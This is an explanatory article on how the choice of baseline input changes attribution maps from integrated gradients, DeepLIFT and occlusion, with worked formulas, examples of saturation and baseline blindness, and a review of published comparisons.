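# How the choice of baseline input changes attribution maps

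## Attribution methods that measure features against a baseline

An attribution map gives each feature of an input a score for how much it raised or lowered one output of a trained model. For a neural network that classifies photographs, the features are pixel values and the output is usually the score of a single class, such as "goldfinch". The map then has the same shape as the photograph, and researchers display it as a heatmap. People use these maps to check what a network depends on. For example, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) computes them for a network that grades diabetic eye disease, where a specialist may want to know which spots on a retinal image led to the grade.

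Many attribution methods score features by comparing the input with a baseline, a second input that represents the absence of those features. The user chooses the baseline, and a different choice can produce a different map from the same network and photograph.

Claiming that a feature raised an output means comparing a case with the feature to a case without it, so the claim needs a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues connect this to how people assign blame, which involves considering what would have happened without the cause. An image classifier offers no direct way to make that comparison, because it computes with a fixed number of pixel values and no value represents a missing feature. In cooperative game theory, from which integrated gradients descends, a player can be left out because a game has a defined payoff for every subset of its players. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature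 Attribution Baselines* (2020) draws this contrast and notes that most machine-learning models cannot handle arbitrary missing inputs.

So the user has to supply stand-in values. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) call the stand-in a reference and suggest that users ask, "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" With a black image as the baseline, the scores account for the difference between the output for the photograph and the output for the black image. With a blurred copy of the photograph, they show what the sharp detail contributed.

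### Integrated gradients

Write $f$ for the output under study, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ for the input and $x'$ for the baseline. The gradient of $f$ is a list of slopes, one per feature, each giving the rate at which the output changes when that feature alone changes slightly. A gradient at the photograph describes only tiny changes to the photograph. Integrated gradients (IG), the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, instead follows the straight line from the baseline to the input. Every feature moves along this line in step, from its baseline value to its actual value. IG averages the slope for feature $i$ over the line and multiplies the average by the distance that the feature has moved:

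$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The number $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. If the baseline is black, the images in between are copies of the photograph at increasing brightness. The baseline affects both the factor in front, which is zero for any feature that already has its baseline value, and the images at which the method takes gradients.

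For a large network nobody can solve the integral exactly. Software replaces it with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

In 2017 Sundararajan and colleagues found that a sum over 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5% of the integral. They used 100 to 1,000 steps for a highly nonlinear translation network.

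The exact scores add up to a known total. As $\alpha$ grows, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum over all features of $(x_i - x'_i)$ times the slope for feature $i$. Integrating that rate from 0 to 1 gives the whole change in output between baseline and input:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x')$$

This property is completeness. It holds for every baseline, although the total depends on the output at the baseline chosen.

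### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, introduced by Shrikumar and colleagues, runs the network once on the input and once on the baseline, with no intermediate images between them, and records the activation of every internal unit in each run. The difference between a unit's two activations is called its difference from reference, written $\Delta$. DeepLIFT then works backwards from the output, dividing the output's difference among the units of each earlier layer until it reaches the input features.

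The bookkeeping uses multipliers. For a unit $x$ and a later unit $t$, DeepLIFT takes the part of $\Delta t$ that it credits to $x$ and divides that part by $\Delta x$. The result, written $m_{\Delta x \Delta t}$, is a slope measured over a finite step. Where a unit is a weighted sum of its inputs, the multiplier for each input is its weight. Where a unit applies a nonlinear function to a single number, the Rescale rule sets the multiplier to the ratio of the two differences:

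$$m_{\Delta x \Delta y} = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta x}$$

The method combines multipliers from successive layers as the chain rule combines derivatives, multiplying them along each path through the network and adding the products across paths. An input feature's score is its $\Delta x_i$ times the resulting multiplier. When a unit's two activations are nearly equal, the ratio becomes numerically unstable, so the method uses the ordinary gradient instead.

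A unit that computes $\max(0, x - 10)$ shows the effect of the finite step. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 11, the unit's output rises from 0 to 1. The Rescale multiplier is 1/11, so the input's score is 1, the same as the rise in output. Multiplying the input by its gradient would give 11, and the constant in the formula would need a score of −10 to bring the total to 1.

Shrikumar and colleagues proposed a second rule, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative contributions separately. Once a user has chosen a rule, the reference is the only setting that matters much, according to *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), a paper on software for computing attributions.

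DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule is closely related to IG. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that it amounts to ordinary backpropagation with each nonlinearity's slope replaced by its average slope between the baseline activation and the actual one. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) includes a theorem that the scores DeepLIFT assigns within one layer equal those IG would assign there. Across several layers the scores can differ, because the chain rule does not generally hold for finite steps. Sundararajan and colleagues gave an example of two networks that compute the same function but have different internal structures and receive different DeepLIFT scores. IG gives both networks the same scores because it depends only on the function.

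DeepLIFT is designed to satisfy completeness, which Shrikumar and colleagues call summation-to-delta. Ancona and colleagues showed that this property can fail when a network multiplies two internal signals, as the gates in some recurrent networks do. Their example is the function $\max(0, x_1 - 1)\cdot\max(0, x_2)$. Between the baseline (0, 0) and the input (2, 1), the output rises from 0 to 1, but their formulation of DeepLIFT gives each feature a score of 1, for a total of 2. IG gives 0.75 and 0.25. In their 2017 experiments, DeepLIFT usually approximated IG well, particularly for simple models, but diverged from it in recurrent networks with such gates.

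### Occlusion

Occlusion works without gradients or access to the network's interior. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered the face of a Pomeranian, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply, and with the face covered and a nearby ball left visible, the network's top answer became "tennis ball". The usual score for a patch $P$ is the output before covering minus the output after:

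$$\mathrm{Occ}_P(x) = f(x) - f(x_{P \leftarrow v})$$

Here $x_{P \leftarrow v}$ is the input with patch $P$ replaced by the fill value $v$. The fill value acts as a baseline for the patch alone, whereas IG and DeepLIFT use a baseline for the whole image.

Patch size also affects the occlusion map. Ancona and colleagues found that occluding a photograph with grey squares highlighted its main subject only when the squares were large. An appendix to *Grad-CAM* (2016), a paper on another way of locating the image regions behind a prediction, compares squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and uses 35 as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness. Two occlusion maps with different fill values are therefore comparable only if their patches are the same size.

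Ancona and colleagues also expressed occlusion of a single feature in terms of gradients. With a fill value of zero, the score equals $x_i$ times the average slope for feature $i$ as that feature moves from zero to its actual value and the others stay at theirs. In IG, all the features move together. Occlusion scores have no fixed total because each is computed separately, by changing one feature of an otherwise intact input.

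### Saturation in a function of two features

The methods differ even on a simple function such as $f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, with the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). The output rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 when the two features sum to 1, then stays at 1. Shrikumar and colleagues use a network of this kind to motivate DeepLIFT.

The function is flat at the input, so both gradients are zero. Occlusion also gives both features a score of 0, because setting $x_1$ to 0 leaves the output at $\min(1, 0 + 1) = 1$, and the same holds for $x_2$ by symmetry. Yet these two features alone raised the output from 0 to 1.

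IG follows the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$ as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, so the sum of the features is $2\alpha$. The output's slope with respect to each feature is 1 while $\alpha$ is below one half and 0 afterwards, so it averages 0.5. Each feature moves by 1, so its attribution is $1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$.

To apply DeepLIFT, we write the function as a small network, $f = 1 - \max(0, z)$ with $z = 1 - x_1 - x_2$. Between baseline and input, $z$ goes from 1 to −1 and $\max(0, z)$ goes from 1 to 0, so the Rescale multiplier is $(-1)/(-2) = 0.5$. The two minus signs between each feature and the output cancel, so each feature again receives 0.5. DeepLIFT agrees with IG here because the network has a single nonlinear step, and the methods differ only when several such steps combine.

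This flattening is called saturation: the output depends on a feature but has stopped responding to changes in it. Occlusion's score of zero is correct in the sense that removing one feature alone would not change the output. IG and DeepLIFT instead divide the output's rise from the baseline among the features. A patch that covers both features in the example would score 1, which is one reason larger patches can reveal what smaller ones miss. Similarly, in a photograph where either of two ears is enough to identify a breed, covering one ear may change little.

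Saturation also explains some of the baseline's influence on IG. The interpolation plots in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* show the output of Inception V4, an image classifier, rising at small values of $\alpha$ and then levelling off, with the large gradients concentrated near the start of the line. When this happens, most of the IG score comes from images that look more like the baseline than the photograph, so changing the baseline changes these images. The article shows this for a few photographs and one network, so it does not establish how common the pattern is. On the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues found in 2017 that IG performed about as well as multiplying gradient by input, and they inferred that saturation was uncommon there.

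The choice of output can introduce saturation too. Classifiers usually compute an unbounded score, the logit, then convert it to a probability. Suppose the logit is $x_1 + x_2$ and the baseline is (0, 0), where the probability is 0.5. With $x_1 = 50$ and $x_2 = 0$, the probability is almost 1, and $x_1$ receives a DeepLIFT score of 0.5. With both features at 100, the probability is still almost 1, so each receives only 0.25, although each raises the logit by twice as much as $x_1$ did in the first case. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore compute scores for the logit.

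### Completeness as a check on the arithmetic

When a new baseline yields a different map, the change might come from the baseline or from a poor approximation of the integral. Completeness helps distinguish the two causes. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend comparing the sum of the IG scores with $f(x) - f(x')$ and using more steps if the gap is large.

In the two-feature example, the attributions should sum to 1. With five steps, the slope is 1 at two points and 0 at three, so each feature gets 0.4 and the total is 0.2 too low. With 25 steps, each feature gets 0.48 and the total is 0.04 too low.

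*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives an example in which changing the baseline changes the integrated gradients (IG) scores. For $f = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1), a baseline of (0, 0) gives scores of 0.5 and 0.5, while a baseline of (1, 0) gives 0 and 1. Both pairs sum to 1, the change in $f$ from baseline to input, as IG requires. Both are also exact, so the difference isn't caused by the number of integration steps.

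A small gap is strong evidence of convergence but not proof, because errors of opposite sign in individual scores can cancel in the sum. The check also cannot rank baselines, since IG passes it with any baseline once the steps are fine enough. DeepLIFT involves no integral, so a large gap there points to an operation that its rules do not handle. Occlusion has no total to check, but it also involves no approximation, so if changing only the fill value changes a deterministic network's occlusion map, the network responded differently to the filled images.

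### Black images and zero vectors

A black baseline is the same as a zero baseline when pixel values start at 0 for black, though papers often treat the two terms as interchangeable in general. Sundararajan and colleagues define their black image as one with all pixel intensities at zero, and Shrikumar and colleagues use all zeros for MNIST because the background of the digits is zero.

Many networks, however, receive preprocessed pixel values. Zeiler and Fergus subtracted each pixel's mean over the training images, which left inputs between roughly −128 and 128. If a pixel's mean is 120 on a scale from 0 to 255, black becomes −120 and a medium brightness of 120 becomes 0. The zero vector is then the average training image. If the preprocessing instead subtracts one mean per colour channel, the zero vector is a uniform field of the average colour, usually a dull grey or brown.

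Mistaking a zero vector for a black image matters because zero is a common default baseline. The single-feature occlusion that Ancona and colleagues study replaces features with zero, and Shrikumar and colleagues point out that multiplying gradient by input implies a zero baseline. In a network whose inputs are centered on the mean, IG with a zero vector compares each pixel with the average, so black pixels differ from the baseline, which they would not if the baseline were a true black image.

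The same ambiguity arises outside photography. In *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models*, Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2023) applied IG to maps of brain activity and averaged the scores from two baselines, an all-zero input and the mean of the dataset. If they had first subtracted the dataset's mean from every input, the two baselines would have been identical, so a reader who wants to reproduce a "zero baseline" needs to know the preprocessing.

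### Signed scores, absolute values and rankings

A positive attribution score means that the feature raised the output relative to the baseline, and a negative score means that the feature lowered it. In a retinal image, Sundararajan and colleagues found negative scores inside the lesions and positive scores around their edges, and concluded that the network was using the lesions' boundaries. A plot of absolute values would show both the inside and the edge as important, hiding the difference in sign that supports this conclusion.

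Such plots are nonetheless common. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* plots its maps by summing each pixel's scores over the colour channels, taking the absolute value, and capping the result at the 99th percentile so that a few extreme pixels do not dominate the picture. A pixel with +0.3 in the red channel and −0.3 in the blue appears dark, as though it had no effect. The plotted values also no longer add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, so readers cannot check completeness from the picture.

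Even signed maps need a legend, because papers assign colours differently. Ancona and colleagues colour positive contributions red and negative ones blue. In the occlusion maps of *Grad-CAM*, blue marks evidence for the class, meaning regions that lower the class score when covered, and red marks regions that raise it.

For comparisons across many images, researchers often turn to Spearman rank correlation, which measures how far two maps agree on the order of the features. Rank the $n$ features by score in each map, and let $d_i$ be the difference between the two ranks of feature $i$. If there are no ties,

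$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

The value is 1 when the orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. It depends only on order, so doubling every score in a map doesn't change it. Each feature also counts equally, so in a photograph thousands of faint background pixels can outweigh the few that a viewer would notice. Sarpong and Commey cite an earlier comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

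The measured similarity of two attribution maps can depend on whether the comparison uses signed scores or absolute values. Suppose one map gives three features the scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives them −0.6, −0.3 and −0.1. The correlation between the maps is −1 for the signed scores but 1 for the absolute values, and heatmaps of the absolute values look the same.

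## Why the baseline can hide a feature or reverse a ranking

Some effects of the baseline follow from the formulas alone, so they hold for every network. They are easiest to see with single-colour baselines, in which every pixel has the same value. In the examples below, pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the network receives them without further preprocessing.

### A feature that matches its baseline value

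If a feature has the same value in the input and in the baseline, all three methods give it a score of zero. IG multiplies a finite average slope by $x_i - x'_i$, which is zero. DeepLIFT multiplies the feature's difference from reference, also zero, by a multiplier that can be large. Shrikumar and colleagues keep multipliers non-zero for internal units with no net difference, because positive and negative changes may have cancelled inside such a unit. An input pixel has no such parts, so its score stays at zero. Occlusion overwrites the feature with a fill value equal to its current value, so the input doesn't change and a deterministic network returns the same output.

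This argument doesn't use the network's weights. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) write in *A Note about* that, for IG, such features "are guaranteed to receive zero attribution", regardless of the architecture or parameters. This is baseline blindness, a zero score for a feature whether or not the model relies on it.

A feature close to its baseline value tends to get a small but nonzero IG score, because the size of the score is at most $|x_i - x'_i|$ times the steepest slope along the line from the baseline to the input. With a black baseline and the usual scale from 0 to 255, a dark pixel of value 10 differs from the baseline by 0.04 of the range, and a bright pixel of value 200 differs by 0.78. The dark pixel would need an average slope 20 times as steep to get the same score as the bright one.

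In a colour photograph, the rule applies to each channel separately. A pure red pixel matches a black baseline in green and blue but not in red, so it can still appear on the map. A pixel is certain to disappear only if it matches in all three channels.

Occlusion with a patch leaves the input unchanged only where every pixel under the patch already has the fill colour. A black patch over an area that is half black and half white changes the input, and every pixel under it gets the resulting score, including the black ones. Overlapping patches spread scores further. Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, moved a 50-pixel square in steps of 25 pixels and gave each pixel the average score of all the squares that covered it. With a black fill, this procedure would give a black pixel near a bright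 edge a score that came from its neighbours, while a pixel deep inside a large black area would still get zero.

Zero is the correct score for a feature that the network ignores, and Sundararajan and colleagues make this an axiom. But a feature whose value equals the baseline also scores zero, so a blank area on a heatmap can have either cause. Ancona and colleagues trace this ambiguity to the requirement that the baseline be a possible input, which makes a real value equal to the baseline look the same as a placeholder for a missing one.

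Completeness does not expose the hidden feature either, because the other features' attributions can still add up to the full change in output. In the earlier example of $x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1), a baseline of (1, 0) gives the first feature an attribution of 0 and the second an attribution of 1, even though setting $x_1$ to 0 would reduce the output to 0.

### The three methods in a linear model

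A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results to a constant:

$$f(x) = c + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i$$

Its slope for feature $i$ is $w_i$ everywhere, so the average slope in IG is $w_i$ too. DeepLIFT's multiplier for a weighted sum is the weight. For occlusion, replacing $x_i$ with $b_i$ leaves every other term as it was, and the output changes by the difference in that one term. All three methods give feature $i$ the score

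$$w_i(x_i - b_i)$$

where $b_i$ is the baseline or fill value for that feature.

Ancona and colleagues proved this agreement for a baseline of zero, and their proof also covers gradient times input. With any other baseline, gradient times input differs from the other methods because it has no baseline to set and always returns $w_i x_i$. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) defines single-feature occlusion with a general value $b_i$ in place of zero, the form used here.

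The linear model is useful because any difference between two of its maps must come from the baseline. IG is exact with a single step, nothing saturates, and the choice of method makes no difference. Even the occlusion scores, which in general have no fixed total, add up to $f(x) - f(b)$.

### Three features and three baselines

Take weights of (5, 1, 2), a constant of 0 and the input (0.1, 0.9, 0.5). The output is $0.5 + 0.9 + 1.0 = 2.4$. Black, mid-grey and white baselines give these scores:

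| Baseline | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Sum of scores | $f(x) - f(b)$ | Order by magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 − 0 | $x_3, x_2, x_1$ |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | −2.0 | 0.4 | 0 | −1.6 | 2.4 − 4 | $x_1, x_2, x_3$ |
| White (1) | −4.5 | −0.1 | −1.0 | −5.6 | 2.4 − 8 | $x_1, x_3, x_2$ |

Every row satisfies completeness. With the black baseline, $x_3$ ranks first and $x_1$ last. The mid-grey baseline reverses this order, and $x_3$ gets zero attribution because its value, 0.5, equals the baseline.

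Changing the baseline from black to a grey of value $b$ subtracts $w_i b$ from each score, whatever the input. The subtraction is largest for $x_1$, which has the largest weight, 5. Against black, $x_1$ scores only 0.5 because its value of 0.1 is almost black. Against mid-grey, it is 0.4 darker than the baseline and scores −2.0.

The ranks by magnitude are (3, 2, 1) for black and (1, 2, 3) for grey, so the rank differences are 2, 0 and −2. The Spearman correlation is

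$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\,(4 + 0 + 4)}{3\,(9 - 1)} = -1$$

White correlates at −0.5 with black and at 0.5 with grey.

This reversal is in the magnitudes, which an absolute-value heatmap displays. Signed scores rank the features $x_3, x_2, x_1$ from highest to lowest with a black baseline and $x_2, x_3, x_1$ with a grey one, and the two rankings have a correlation of 0.5. Changing the baseline can also flip every sign without changing the absolute values. For example, three pixels of value 0.5 with weights of 1, 2 and 3 score 0.5, 1 and 1.5 against black, and −0.5, −1 and −1.5 against white.

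### Which features can change places

Because a feature that matches the baseline scores zero, changing the baseline can reverse the ranking of any two features $i$ and $j$ of a linear model that have non-zero weights and different values, $x_i$ and $x_j$. A single-colour baseline of value $x_i$ gives feature $i$ a score of zero and feature $j$ a non-zero score of $w_j(x_j - x_i)$, so $j$ ranks higher by magnitude. A baseline of value $x_j$ ranks $i$ higher. Both baselines are valid images, because each uses a value that already occurs in the input.

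The proof works even if one weight is a thousand times the other, but the range of baselines that demotes the heavier feature is then very narrow. Between the two values, the magnitudes are equal when the baseline is

$$b^* = \frac{|w_i|\,x_i + |w_j|\,x_j}{|w_i| + |w_j|}$$

This is a weighted average, so it lies closer to the value of the feature with the larger weight. For $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the example, it is $(0.5 + 0.9)/6$, or about 0.23. Black is below 0.23 and mid-grey is above it, so the two features swap ranks between the black and grey rows of the table.

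In a linear model, switching between single-colour baselines can reorder pixels of different brightness, but it doesn't change the order by magnitude within a uniform area. Pixels of equal value have scores in the same ratio as their weights under any single-colour baseline, except one that matches their value, which gives them all a score of zero.

Sliding the baseline gradually from black to white shows how often the order can change with only three features:

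| Baseline value | Order by magnitude |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.10 | $x_3, x_2, x_1$ |
| 0.10 to 0.21 | $x_2, x_3, x_1$ |
| 0.21 to 0.23 | $x_2, x_1, x_3$ |
| 0.23 to 0.63 | $x_1, x_2, x_3$ |
| 0.63 to 1 | $x_1, x_3, x_2$ |

Five of the six possible rankings of the three features occur, so each feature ranks first for at least one baseline. Each ranking correctly describes the difference between the input and a particular grey image.

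An example from Ancona and colleagues illustrates the same point. Their model predicts capital after ten years as $1.05 x_1 + 10 x_2$, from investments of \$100,000 in $x_1$ and \$1,000 in $x_2$. Compared with investing nothing, the investments contribute \$105,000 and \$10,000 to a total of \$115,000 (the paper misprints the \$10,000 as \$1,000). They use the example to distinguish where to put an extra dollar from what produced the capital. An extra dollar should go into $x_2$, which has the larger slope, but $x_1$ contributed more of the capital. A different baseline can change the ranking of contributions too. If an investor would have put \$99,000 into $x_1$ in any case, the contributions are \$1,050 and \$10,000, and $x_2$ ranks first.

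### Shared zeros in rank correlations

Giving zero attribution to pixels that match the baseline can also make maps from unrelated networks look alike. In a 2018 workshop paper, Adebayo and colleagues reported that IG maps hardly changed when they replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, which would mean the maps reflect little of what the network has learned. Sundararajan and Taly replied that on MNIST the similarity came largely from the baseline. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, so a black baseline gives them zero attribution in every network's map. Adebayo and colleagues had also taken absolute values, which put all those zeros at the bottom of the pixel rankings for both the trained and randomized networks.

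A short calculation shows how strong this effect is. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the features score zero in both maps, the remaining scores are positive, and their orders in the two maps are unrelated. If tied features share their average rank, the Spearman correlation for a large number of features is about

$$\rho = \frac{3p}{3p + (1-p)^2}$$

The correlation between two maps that have nothing in common except their zeros is 0.86 when half the features are zero and 0.98 when 80% are. Sundararajan and Taly found a similar effect in a simulation with random vectors of 784 values, the size of an MNIST image. The correlation exceeded 0.8 when half the positions were zero.

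They then compared only the pixels that were not black, averaging over 50 images. The correlation between the trained network's map and the randomised network's map fell sharply as soon as the output layer had random weights, then levelled off at about 0.4. They attribute the remaining correlation to the factor $x_i - x'_i$, which is the same in both maps because it depends only on the photograph and the baseline. Multiplying the same images by unrelated random vectors produced an average correlation of 0.424. When they included all pixels but kept the signs, the correlation fell to 0.

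The reply covers one small network and one dataset, and its authors helped to design IG. But its explanation of the shared zeros rests on arithmetic, so it applies to any comparison of absolute-value maps made with a common baseline. When much of the image has the baseline colour, a high correlation between two such maps is therefore weak evidence that two networks use the same features.

### A baseline on the flat part of the function

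In a non-linear model, a baseline can hide features whose values are quite different from it. For the saturated function from the previous section, $f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, at the input (1, 1), IG and DeepLIFT give each feature a score of 0.5 when the baseline is black. With a mid-grey baseline of (0.5, 0.5), both methods give each feature a score of zero.

At the grey baseline $x_1 = x_2 = 0.5$, the output $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ is already at its maximum of 1. It stays there along the whole path to the input $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, so the gradients on the path are zero and so are the IG scores. In DeepLIFT, the quantity $z = 1 - x_1 - x_2$ goes from 0 to −1 while $\max(0, z)$ stays at 0, which makes the multiplier zero. Occlusion also gives zero, because replacing either feature with grey leaves the output at $\min(1, 0.5 + 1) = 1$. These scores satisfy completeness, since the output is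 1 at both the baseline and the input and the scores should therefore sum to zero.

The scores shrink steadily as the baseline approaches 0.5. For a grey baseline of value $b$ below 0.5, the output at the baseline is $2b$. Both IG and DeepLIFT give each feature half of the remaining $1 - 2b$, or $0.5 - b$. At $b = 0.4$, each feature scores only 0.1.

Individual scores can be nonzero even when their total is zero. In the three-feature linear model, a grey baseline of value 0.3 gives the same output as the input, 2.4, and the scores of −1.0, 0.6 and 0.4 cancel. In the saturated function, every score is zero because no feature changes the output anywhere on the line between the baseline and the input. The map is therefore blank, even though both features were needed to raise the output from 0 to 1.

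### Killer whales, chosen colours and blood sugar

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (*Distill*, January 2020) contains the best-known pictures of baseline blindness. One photograph shows a killer whale, which Inception V4 classifies correctly with high confidence. The IG map with a black baseline leaves the black parts of the whale unmarked.

The article then lets readers choose a colour from a segmented version of a photograph, and recomputes the map with a uniform image of that colour as the baseline. Pixels of the chosen colour go unmarked even where they belong to the main object. Which colour goes unmarked therefore depends on the baseline, which rules out the explanation that the network doesn't use black pixels.

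*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) had already shown IG maps with a black baseline that failed to highlight black pixels, and noted that any constant baseline has this defect. It used the same architecture as the *Distill* article, with pretrained weights from the same library, so the two results are hardly independent. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2020) used a different network, DenseNet121, and found that maps with a zero baseline mostly missed objects made of dark pixels. In 2026 Sarpong and Commey still listed sensitivity to the baseline among the common failures of attribution methods.

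These pictures confirm the arithmetic on real photographs, but they do not show that the network relied on the black pixels, which would get zero attribution either way. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of a black camera, whose pixels get zero attribution with a black baseline, and adds that these pixels very likely contribute to the prediction "camera". That is a reasonable guess, but it rests on intuition. Testing it would require changing the black pixels to another colour or using another baseline.

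A baseline can also hide features in data other than images. The *Distill* article describes a hypothetical medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. A patient arrives with a blood sugar of 0, the model predicts a high risk, and a doctor runs IG with a baseline of all zeros. IG gives blood sugar an attribution of 0, although a level of 0 would be fatal.

Zero is a poor stand-in for "not measured" in this model because a blood sugar of 0 has a medical meaning. It also causes trouble for healthy patients, whose normal blood sugar would tend to receive a large negative score because it lowers the predicted risk a great deal compared with a level of 0. If the baseline is a normal level instead, the patient at 0 gets a high score for blood sugar and a healthy patient gets a score of zero. Few doctors would object to the healthy patient's score, since a normal reading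 needs no explanation.

### Whether zero is the right score

The defence of blindness rests on that last case. A baseline stands for absence, so a feature at its baseline value is absent by definition and should score zero. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* acknowledges that this property is central to what a baseline is. In the three-feature example, $x_3$ scores zero against mid-grey because it is already mid-grey. It contributes nothing to the difference of −1.6 between the two outputs, so any other score in the linear model would misstate its share.

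The defence is convincing when the baseline value carries no information. For object recognition, Sundararajan and colleagues argue that a black image signifies the absence of objects, and they ask users to check that the network's output for that image is near zero. Handwritten digits seem to fit this description because they are strokes of ink on an empty background.

Blank space in an image can be informative. Ancona and colleagues show an IG map of a handwritten zero in which the blank centre scores highly, and they suggest that the missing strokes may be a good clue that the digit is a zero. They had scaled their images so that the background was −1 and the ink 1, so their baseline of 0 was mid-grey. If they had used the background value as the baseline, the blank centre would have scored exactly 0, whatever the network had learned about it.

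A black baseline can hide the pixels that matter most to a model that uses darkness as evidence. Suppose a crude detector of dark skin lesions outputs the average darkness of four pixels, $f(x) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4)$. The input has two black lesion pixels and two skin pixels of value 0.8, so the output is 0.6. With a white baseline, which has an output of 0, each lesion pixel gets an attribution of 0.25 and each skin pixel gets 0.05. With a black baseline, each lesion pixel gets 0 and each skin pixel gets −0.2.

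The scores from the black baseline correctly show that the pale skin lowered the output by 0.4 relative to an all-black image, but they do little to explain why the output is as high as 0.6. The problem can be found by checking the baseline's output, which is 1, the highest possible. In this model, black therefore represents the most evidence there can be, so black pixels can't be treated as absent features.

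The same check misses a model that responds to contrast. Let $u$ be the value of a light patch and $v$ the value of a dark patch beside it, as on a killer whale, and let the output be $\max(0, u - v)$. A white patch next to a black one gives the input (1, 0) and an output of 1. Every single-colour baseline has an output of 0, because a uniform image contains no contrast, so they all pass. For a baseline of value $b$, IG, DeepLIFT and occlusion all give

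$$\text{light patch: } 1 - b \qquad\qquad \text{dark patch: } b$$

The attributions sum to 1 with all three baselines. With a black baseline, the light patch gets all the attribution. With a white baseline, the dark patch gets it all, and with mid-grey the two patches get equal shares. But the model's output depends on both patches, and painting the dark one white would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

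Checking for completeness or a near-zero output at the baseline does not distinguish these three maps. The dark patch's zero attribution is correct relative to a black baseline, but it would be false to conclude that the model does not use the patch. Readers can easily make this mistake when a heatmap is shown without its baseline. Sarpong and Commey argue that attribution results have meaning only relative to the assumptions behind them, and that studies should report those assumptions along with the map.

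Margeloiu and colleagues faced this problem with a ResNet-18 that they trained on photographs of melanomas, moles and benign keratoses. Dark colour is strongly associated with melanoma, so they rejected a black baseline, which they argued would give the lesion almost no importance. They inferred this from the formula and did not measure it. Lesions are more often dark brown than pure black, so their scores would shrink but not disappear.

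A black baseline could also hide a classifier's mistakes. Some of the maps that Margeloiu and colleagues produced with other methods highlighted dark regions and hairs that have no bearing on the diagnosis. A black baseline would fade these features along with the lesion. The researchers instead used baselines of random noise for their IG maps.

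## Blur, noise, distant images and training samples as baselines

Because a single-colour baseline hides pixels of its own colour, researchers have proposed baselines that vary from pixel to pixel. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) compared four of them: the valid image farthest from the photograph, a blurred copy of the photograph, uniform random noise, and Gaussian noise centred on the photograph. It then averaged over many baselines, drawn either from noise or from the training data. A 2024 technical review, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, still lists the same main alternatives to black and white. Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) write in *FRInGe* that the choice between an all-zero image and noise can change an explanation qualitatively.

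The examples below keep the pixel scale from 0 to 1, and many again use the linear model, where feature $i$ scores $w_i(x_i - b_i)$. The results are derived mathematically, so they hold exactly for the functions given, but they don't measure how large an effect is in a trained network.

### Baselines that depend on the input or on chance

Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, classify baselines in two ways. A baseline is static if every input gets the same one, and dynamic if different inputs can get different ones. It is deterministic if computing it twice for the same input always gives the same result, and stochastic if the result can vary. They classify the common choices as follows:

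| Baseline | Across inputs | Across runs |
|---|---|---|
| Single colour | static | deterministic |
| Maximum distance | dynamic | deterministic |
| Blurred copy | dynamic | stochastic |
| Gaussian noise around the input | dynamic | stochastic |
| Uniform noise | dynamic | stochastic |
| Expectation over training samples | static | stochastic |
| Neutral (a point on the decision boundary) | static | deterministic |

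Two of these entries depend on how the user computes the baseline. A Gaussian blur of fixed width always gives the same result for the same photograph, so it is deterministic by the definition above. Haug and colleagues used tabular data, whose columns have no natural order, and averaged the blur over 1,000 reorderings of the columns. If the reorderings are random, the result can vary between runs. Uniform noise is dynamic only if each input gets a new draw, and reusing one saved noise image makes the baseline static.

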